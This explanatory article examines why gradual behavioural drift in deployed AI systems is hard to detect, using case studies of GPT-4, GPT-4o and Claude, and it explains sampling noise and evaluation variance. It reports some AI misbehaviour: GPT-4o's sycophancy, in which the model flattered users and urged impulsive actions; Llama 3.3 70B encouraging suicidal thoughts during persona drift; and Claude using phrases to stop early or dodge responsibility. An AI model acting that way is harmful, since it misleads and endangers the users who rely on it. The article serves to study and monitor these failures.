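# Why gradual change in the behaviour of AI systems is hard to detect

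## What counts as gradual change in an AI system's behaviour?

Companies keep changing the chatbots and coding assistants that people use every day. A provider may retrain the underlying model, rewrite its instructions or shorten the time it reasons before answering, usually without changing the product's name. Over weeks or months, the system may start to flatter users more or refuse requests it used to accept. Its behaviour can also shift gradually within one long conversation, even though nobody has altered the system. Both are cases of drift, a change over time in how an AI system tends to behave.

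### Behaviour as a tendency

The word "tends" matters because a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to the same question. It writes its reply piece by piece. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's model Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random. A model's output distribution is the full range of answers it could give to a prompt, each with its probability. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) represents a model as a probability distribution π over pairs (z, y), conditional on a prompt x, where z is the written reasoning and y is the answer.

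Suppose a model refuses a certain borderline request in 30% of attempts. A user who gets an answer on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday is seeing sampling noise, chance variation that occurs even when the system has not changed. If the refusal rate later moves to 40%, the model has drifted, but the user may still get the same two replies, and neither reply would reveal whether the rate had changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" for stable tendencies like this, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown, and "disposition drift" for any change in them.

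The meaning of "behavioural drift" varies between papers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "baseline behavioural drift" for the variation in output when an identical prompt is run repeatedly, which is mostly sampling noise. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) reserve "behavioral drift" for unintended changes that can break an application. A broader sense that includes improvements is more useful for studying detection, because an improvement can be as hard to see as a decline.

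*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, sorts what a system can do with a request into a few types of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a human. Its drift statistic measures the difference between two versions as the share of requests for which they produce different types of outcome. The statistic counts all such changes, including any that may be improvements, and misses changes in the content of an answer whose type stays the same. Randomness in the outcomes can also obscure a real change. Two independent runs of the unchanged model above disagree on the borderline request with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. After the refusal rate rises from 30% to 40%, an old run and a new run disagree with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46%, an increase of only four points.

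### The layers of a deployed system

The model is only one part of what a user talks to. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes to a deployed system into three layers: the model, the system around it and the surface the user sees.

The model layer consists of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how likely each possible output is. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company trained GPT-5 Instant, then one of the models in ChatGPT, to recognise signs of emotional distress more accurately. Retraining for one purpose can also change other behaviour. Kaplan cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure computer code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A provider can also change this layer through compression, by storing the weights at lower numerical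 precision so that the model costs less to run.

The system layer surrounds the model. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider or operator places before the user's messages), classifiers that screen requests and answers, and routing, which decides which model handles a request. It also includes the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through what it called a "Personality System Prompt Update" in its log. Such a change can alter the tone of every conversation without changing the weights.

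The surface layer is the product people use to reach the model, which may be a website, an app, or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). These products can deliver different versions of a model under the same name. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI tuned for an August 2026 update works only in ChatGPT's Chat experience, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). The model can also change partway through a session. When a user reaches the limit on the slower "Thinking" mode, ChatGPT may continue with another available model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued with newer models.

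### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

A developer who uses a model through an API names it in every request. The name can be a snapshot, which always refers to one fixed version, or an alias, which the provider can redirect to a newer version. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* recommends snapshots for keeping performance and behaviour consistent. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests to the alias `gpt-5.6` go to `gpt-5.6-sol`. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months under `deepseek-chat`, an alias from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

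The format of a model's name does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated version, whereas the similarly named `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic promises not to update a snapshot's weights or configuration, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour.

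A silent update is a change to a deployed system that affects its behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose. Abraham and Bucknall make disclosure the test, so an undisclosed change to a classifier counts even if the weights stay the same, but a documented replacement of the whole model does not. Disclosure can be late or incomplete. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings and, by mistake, on a third called Extended, which was meant for longer reasoning. OpenAI explained this in a log entry dated February 4, the day it restored Extended. Unless OpenAI had announced the change elsewhere, the update was silent for 25 days. In a November 2024 entry, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o mini without describing what had changed.

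Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. None of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined lets outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

### Gradual at the source, or only in appearance

Some change happens in small steps. GPT-4o, for a long time the standard model in ChatGPT, received at least six updates under the same name between August 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI's release notes for the first update said the company could not describe exactly how the responses differed, because measuring and describing such differences was still a matter of research. Some later updates had opposing effects. The January 2025 update slightly increased the model's use of emojis, while early testers of the March update saw fewer of them. A user who does not read release notes would experience these separate updates as a slow change with a few reversals.

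Drift across the turns of a conversation is gradual in a stricter sense, because no one updates anything. In the notation above, π stays the same and x changes, because the prompt that the model answers at turn 50 contains the previous 49 turns. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this drift inside three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it writes. The difference between the average activations for these roles and for the model's ordinary assistant manner gave a direction along which they could place any reply. Coding and other bounded tasks kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, and questions that pressed a model to reflect on its own processes, moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in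 distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved so far that it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

The cause is less certain. One hypothesis, summarised in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking part of what the model attends to as the conversation grows, and the accumulated talk outweighs it. The best-known early result, significant drift within eight rounds, comes from an old model, LLaMA-2-70B (*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, 2026). More recent results vary by model. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models on long coding sessions and found that some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Those sessions were transcripts from other systems, however, so it remains unclear how far each model drifts in its own work.

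Other change only looks gradual. For example, a coding assistant that solves 90% of its tasks could get worse in two ways. The provider could make three small updates, each of which lowers the success rate by three percentage points for every user, or three larger changes, each of which lowers it by nine points for only one third of the users. The success rates, in per cent, would be as follows.

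| | Small updates, every user | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| After the first change | 87 | 81 | 90 | 90 | 87 |
| After the second change | 84 | 81 | 81 | 90 | 84 |
| After the third change | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The averages are identical at every step, so anyone who watches only the overall figure, or the general mood on a forum, cannot tell the two cases apart. Yet in the second case every user experiences one abrupt drop, and users disagree about when it happened, or whether it happened at all. Something close to this happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Three separate changes affected different slices of traffic on different schedules, and according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, together they looked like "broad, inconsistent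 degradation".

The two cases need different methods of detection. Splitting the records by user group, product and date exposes a staggered change, because each group shows a clear step. A change that is gradual at its source has no such step, so it can be detected only by comparing present behaviour with a record or memory of behaviour from much earlier. Drift within a conversation is easier to check, by asking the same question in a fresh conversation and comparing the answers.

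### Noticing, establishing and explaining

People who say that a model "has changed" may mean that they noticed a difference, that how it tends to behave has shifted, or that they know what caused the shift. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Random variation in a model's output is easy to mistake for a change in the system. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day, but the function it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. They interpreted this as a sign of an unannounced change in the infrastructure. However, they ran each prompt only three to five times, and they report that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. With so few runs, chance explains the difference about as well as an update does. They acknowledge that a shift in behaviour could come from new weights,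 safety policies, the serving system or ordinary randomness. To rule out randomness, Kaplan borrows the null test from the measurement sciences. It compares two samples from the same unchanged model to show how large a difference chance alone produces.

Stronger evidence that a system has changed can still leave the cause uncertain. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) examined how far chatbots endorse pseudo-science, including Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In October 2025, Grok 4's scores for one ethnonationalist prompt on the web ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75. The mean through the API was 24.8 both times. Such a large reduction in spread, from 82 points to 5 and only on the web, is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests a change in the system or surface layer rather than the weights. The paper attributes it to a silent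 configuration change, but its only evidence for the specific cause is a post, shared by Musk, that cited internal sources about new system prompts, and xAI published no documentation.

A change in behaviour can also have causes in two layers at once, such as the model's weights and its reasoning setting. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, part of it subtly harmful. As long as the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no different from those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. This shows that an operator who lowers reasoning effort to save money could expose a change that entered the weights months earlier, and that a search for the cause would miss that earlier change if it stopped at the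 most recent one. The experiment covers only two small models and deliberately induced drift, so it does not show how often this happens in commercial services.

Slow change is hard to detect, even before anyone asks what caused it. No visible event marks it, so nobody has a particular reason to compare today's answers with last month's. At any moment, the shift is within the normal variation of the system's answers, so nobody can distinguish it from chance using a handful of examples. The baseline is usually someone's imprecise memory of what the system used to do.

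## What happened when real changes went unrecognised for weeks?

In four well-documented cases between 2023 and 2026, a real change went unrecognised, or at least unexplained. The companies investigated three of these cases, and their engineers found specific changes with known dates, although users had often seen what looked like a vague decline. People had usually complained before the company's tests showed anything wrong.

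### GPT-4 in 2023

By July 2023, many enthusiasts had believed for a couple of months that GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, was getting worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it, and they took the denial as gaslighting. They had little evidence beyond their own impressions until *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the model. OpenAI still offered both through its API, so the researchers could ask each the same questions.

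The best-known test in "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" used 500 numbers. For each one, the model had to say whether it was prime, with instructions to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version skipped the reasoning and usually just answered "No". The older GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8% over the same period.

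All 500 numbers were prime, however, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% without doing any mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. Each was in the same range as the original numbers and was the product of two primes above 30, so the model could not take a shortcut such as checking the last digit. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Even the long answers from March contained little real calculation. In one, the model listed all the divisors it needed to check and, without trying any, declared that none worked.

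Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the paper did not show a loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do, whereas its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Most capabilities come from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Companies then repeatedly fine-tune the model at much lower cost, which can bring out or suppress a capability.

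In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this set, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The March result fits less well, because they had judged all the versions equally poor. They had excluded composites with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise, and this may explain part of the difference.

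The result of the programming test also depended on how the answers were scored. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifty easy problems and asked for code only. Between March and June, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. The June version was therefore better at programming but worse at following the instruction to give only code. The change would still have broken software that ran the model's output directly, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such a change can harm users as much as a real loss of ability.

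Average accuracy can also conceal changes in individual answers. On questions from a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers were different. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made a larger number of new ones. For a survey of opinions, Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, which showed how much its answers varied by chance. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, which is more than chance alone could explain.

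The evidence that behaviour had changed was therefore strong, but the cause could only be inferred. Chen and colleagues linked much of the drift to GPT-4 following instructions less closely, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggested fine-tuning as a cause. Neither team found evidence for the popular theory that OpenAI had weakened the model on purpose to save money.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI recognised its next well-known problem within days, but its checks before release had failed to stop it. The company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and tried to please them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday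 the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of test prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one, and those who received it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and these testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured it.

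OpenAI went ahead because users had responded positively, and later described this as the wrong call. Commenting on OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to follow the automated evaluations and A/B tests instead of the testers (Willison, 2025).

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured approval, through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and people sometimes approve of a model that agrees with them. The training had a similar weakness, because OpenAI had added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its shorter first post,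 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it made no prominent announcement and said little in its release notes. People noticed the change quickly anyway, probably because it was large, reached ChatGPT's user base of about 500 million people a week almost at once, and was easy to recognise in a single answer. A weaker form of the same tendency, spread over several updates, might have lasted much longer.

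### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had worsened. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. The reports became more frequent and persistent, and by late August the company had opened an investigation. It found three separate faults in the infrastructure that serves the model.

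The earliest fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's router started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the router misdirected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

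The harm was uneven because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had reached a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 requests and the router misdirects 0.8% of them, or 400. If each request were misdirected independently, about 330 people would be affected, most of them only once. If the routing were completely sticky, the average would be the same, but eight people would have all 50 of their requests misdirected and the other 992 would notice nothing. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these extremes, which helps explain why some users described a serious decline while others saw normal performance.

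The next fault began on August 25, when servers that use Google's TPU chips were misconfigured. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others got obvious errors in their code. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The last fault was harder to trace. In December 2024, engineers found that the system sometimes lost the most probable next word, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could give different results for which word was most probable. They added a workaround, then removed it on August 26, 2025, when they deployed a rewrite of the code that they believed fixed the underlying problem. The removal exposed another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words. That method sometimes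 returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The outcome also depended on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5. It never reproduced the effect on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

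Anthropic's evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes a faulty line of code and corrects it after an error message can still pass a programming test, although a user would find the session slower and more frustrating. The company also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Even a good evaluation would need a very large sample to reveal a fault in 0.8% of requests. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

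Because the faults overlapped, they looked like one random decline. Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for instance, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of all Sonnet 4 requests. When complaints surged on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine. It fixed the routing 30 days after the fault began, on September 4, and needed another two weeks to deploy the fix on every platform.

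### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 also came from three changes, this time in the product around the model. Anthropic found that its API was unaffected.

| Change | In effect | Days | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | 34 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
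| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | March 26 to April 10 | 15 | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| New length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | 4 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's internal tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog inside Claude Code. Users soon reported that the product seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then added a notice at startup and made the effort setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium.

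Some people missed the announcement or did not connect it with their own results. One developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", which cost them about a day of work. The Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that many others complained that the company had not highlighted the change. Even people who read a notice about a changed setting cannot tell from it how much the change will affect their own work.

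Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. To make it cheaper to resume an old session, Anthropic decided to clear the older reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but a bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its own decisions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Their usage limits also seemed to run out faster, probably because the bug stopped the system from reusing stored text.

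This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and internal use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

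The system prompt change told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file) and to keep most final answers under 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each line. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. The company did not say how large that evaluation was. When a team runs many evaluations, one may show a small drop by chance, although a drop in two models makes this less likely.

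Anthropic's public explanation also changed during these weeks. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, its statements at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Later it said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit, and on April 23 it published the full account. Some customers said they felt "gaslit", and one developer complained that other people's reactions had made users question the quality of their own work. Anthropic denied that it had not been transparent and that it had deliberately degraded its models.

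Outside measurements did not settle the size of the decline. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security weakness in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. Veracode's comparison shows almost no difference and does not address what happened to Claude Code in March, although Nolan reported both firms' figures as signs of the problem.

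### What the logs of one heavy user showed

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Her report was issue 42796 on the software site GitHub, titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". She wrote that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences, according to TechRadar, and she supported the claim with an analysis of more than 6,800 recorded sessions. In *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, Peter_Jaeger, a user of the code editor Cursor, asked whether other people were having the same problems, and a reply pointed to Laurenzo's report.

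*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) also contains the text of that analysis. Claude itself wrote it, using what appear to be one engineer's logs of 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1. Until February 12, the model read 6.6 files for every edit. The figure fell to 2.8 over the following weeks and to 2.0 after March 8. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

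The analysis linked this decline to the disappearance of Claude's reasoning from the logs. The share of reasoning that was hidden rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 100% on March 12. Complaints about quality appeared on March 8, the day that share passed 50%. The analysis also estimated that the model's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February. For later periods, when the text was hidden, it estimated the length from a code attached to each block of reasoning.

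Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and posted the same reply on Hacker News as bcherny. He said the update hid the reasoning from the interface but did not reduce it. Locally saved sessions no longer contained the reasoning text, and Claude may have taken its absence from the logs to mean that no reasoning had happened. Cherny confirmed two other changes that could have affected how long the model thought. From February 9, Opus 4.6 set its own amount of reasoning for each task, and in early March the company lowered the default effort.

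Cherny's explanation covers only part of the evidence. The number of files read per edit comes from the model's actions, which remained in the logs. The estimated fall in reasoning by late February also came before the program began hiding anything and before Anthropic lowered the effort setting. Of the changes Cherny named, only the one on February 9 was early enough to explain that fall. Anthropic's later account of the three faults begins in March and does not cover a decline in February.

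The logs also have weaknesses as evidence of a general decline. Their baseline is small. The 72 edits to unread files before February 13 were 6.2% of all edits, which implies a total of about 1,160, compared with roughly 14,900 after March 8. The ratio of reads to edits had already fallen from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, before any change that Cherny named. The engineer also went from running one to three sessions at once in February to running between five and ten or more in early March, across more projects.

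A script that searched for phrases Claude used when trying to stop early or avoid responsibility was triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. This difference is hard to interpret because benvanik had added each phrase in response to a specific incident, so the earlier zero may only mean that nobody was yet looking for those phrases. The logs are good evidence that this engineer's sessions changed, but weaker evidence of why. The disappearance of the reasoning text was the most visible change in early March, so it was an obvious possible cause, but Anthropic had lowered the effort setting only a day or two earlier.

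### Why complaints came before test results

Users try far more combinations of tasks, settings and working habits than a company can test. For example, leaving a session open over lunch was enough to trigger the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. Many Anthropic staff did not use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. Like users, OpenAI's expert testers had an advantage over its automated evaluations, because they could react to a quality that nobody had thought to measure.

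User complaints were still an unreliable sign of a real change. Anthropic began investigating the Claude Code reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Users also complain about models that have not changed, so a rise in complaints is not enough to establish that something is wrong. Even the reports of early August 2025 may have been partly coincidental, since the routing fault then affected less than 1% of requests. Anthropic gave most credit to people who sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

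These cases also make complaints look more reliable than they are. They are well known because someone eventually confirmed a change. Companies rarely publish investigations of complaints that turned out to be unfounded, and a change that nobody noticed produces no complaints.

### What the companies changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. These promises directly address the failure of April 2025, because the company had set aside testers' doubts before that launch.

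After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, which could catch routing errors that tests run elsewhere would miss. These steps did not prevent the 2026 problems, which arose in Claude Code and did not affect the API.

Anthropic's second set of remedies therefore concentrated on the product. More of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and the company would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. For any change that might reduce intelligence, it would add a waiting period and a gradual rollout. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions. One developer quoted by InfoQ (2026) had made a more specific request, to be told whenever the system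 prompt changes.

Gradual rollouts limit the damage from a bad change and let the company compare users who have received it with users who have not. They can also make the change harder for people outside the company to recognise, because quality drops for different users on different dates.

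## How much do the answers of an unchanged model vary?

An unchanged model's answers vary for several reasons, and the effects of these differ greatly in size. Some of the variation comes from the model and the computers that run it. The rest comes from how testers and users word the prompts, choose the questions and score the answers.

### Sampling and temperature

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the software that runs a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using probabilities the model has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

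Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The best pet for a small flat is a", and only three tokens have any real chance.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| fish | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| dog | 10% | 2% | 0% |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the most probable token.

A long answer can vary between runs even when each token is nearly certain. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step, a 200-token answer will include at least one other token 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Each token also depends on the ones before it, so one unlikely token can change the rest of the answer.

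### Why temperature zero does not guarantee one answer

Most commercial services give different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, when the answers should be the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the differences to the order in which computers add numbers.

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so they often have to round after an addition, and the total can therefore depend on the order in which numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004 and round this to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and then 1,008, which it would round to 1,010.

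A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software divides the additions among the chip's cores, and therefore the order of the additions. The chip rounds as it adds, so a different order can give a slightly different total. As a result, the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities on a busy server than on a quiet one. This usually doesn't change the answer, because one token is much more probable than the rest. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one is chosen, and the answer continues from a different word.

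Thinking Machines Lab found that the order in which the cores finish hardly matters when a model is answering. Many people had blamed it for the varying answers, because the cores work in parallel and the order may be unpredictable. But one chip repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. A server would also return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of simultaneous requests. Users can't see or control what other people are sending, so the results look random to them.

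To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore have diverged later, at other points where the top tokens were almost equally likely.

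When the company changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% with the same approach, which is still considerable for a commercial service.

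Even if a model gave the same answer every time, some variation would remain hidden. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that a model at temperature zero still spreads its probability over many tokens. The software picks the most probable token each time, but a slightly different prompt can change which token that is.

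### What happens when the same prompt is repeated

In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, Claire Nicholson measured this variation in gpt-4o-mini, accessed through OpenAI's API, and llama3.1-8b, an open model she ran locally. She ran a main set of 100 prompts 30 times each and a smaller set of 25 prompts 20 times each. The prompts ranged from open-ended requests for gardening advice to a translation that had to contain exactly two sentences. She repeated the prompts exactly, reworded them with synonyms, or fed the previous answer back in, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

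The table gives the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs, then the average vocabulary overlap between two answers, where 1 means they used the same words.

| | gpt-4o-mini | llama3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, same prompt | 0.24; overlap 0.89 | 0.09; overlap 0.97 |
| Temperature 0, reworded prompt | 0.57; overlap 0.63 | 0.27; overlap 0.79 |
| Temperature 0.7, same prompt | 0.99; overlap 0.52 | 0.99; overlap 0.47 |
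| Temperature 0.7, reworded prompt | 1.00; overlap 0.44 | 1.00; overlap 0.40 |

The first figure, 0.24, corresponds to about seven distinct answers in 30 runs. One answer could have appeared 24 times and the other six once each, or all seven could have been about equally common, so the figure does not support Nicholson's interpretation that gpt-4o-mini gives a different output about a quarter of the time. A model that always gave the same answer would still score 0.03 in 30 runs, because that one answer counts as distinct.

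The model llama3.1-8b gave more than one answer at temperature zero even though it processed one request at a time with fixed random seeds, so changes in batch size cannot explain the variation. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the way the software splits up a long prompt can also change the order of additions, but Nicholson did not test whether this was the cause.

Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The study also compared only wording, so two answers that recommend the same vegetables in different sentences count as distinct. A model can be much more consistent when it chooses from a fixed list. When Chen and colleagues repeated their opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed only 2.8% or 7.0% of its answers, depending on the version.

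### The wording of the prompt

Rewording the prompt at temperature zero more than doubled the number of distinct answers for both models. The effect on test scores can be much smaller. Messing tried several versions of the instructions for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four of those versions.

A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Messing excluded this version because many replies were too long and stopped before giving a usable answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have attributed 70% of the variance in the overall score to wording. Sclar and colleagues, whom Messing cites, found a spread of 76 percentage points from formatting alone. A change that disrupts the format of the answer can therefore affect scores far more than a harmless synonym, although both may look minor to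 the person who makes them.

### The choice of questions

A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this question noise from answer noise, the variation in a model's answers to one fixed question. Wang calls them "data noise" and "prediction noise". If A is the score on a question x, and ε stands for the randomness in the answer, then

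Var(A) = Varₓ(E_ε[A]) + Eₓ(Var_ε[A]).

The first term measures how much the model's average score differs from question to question. The second measures how much its score on the same question varies, averaged over all the questions.

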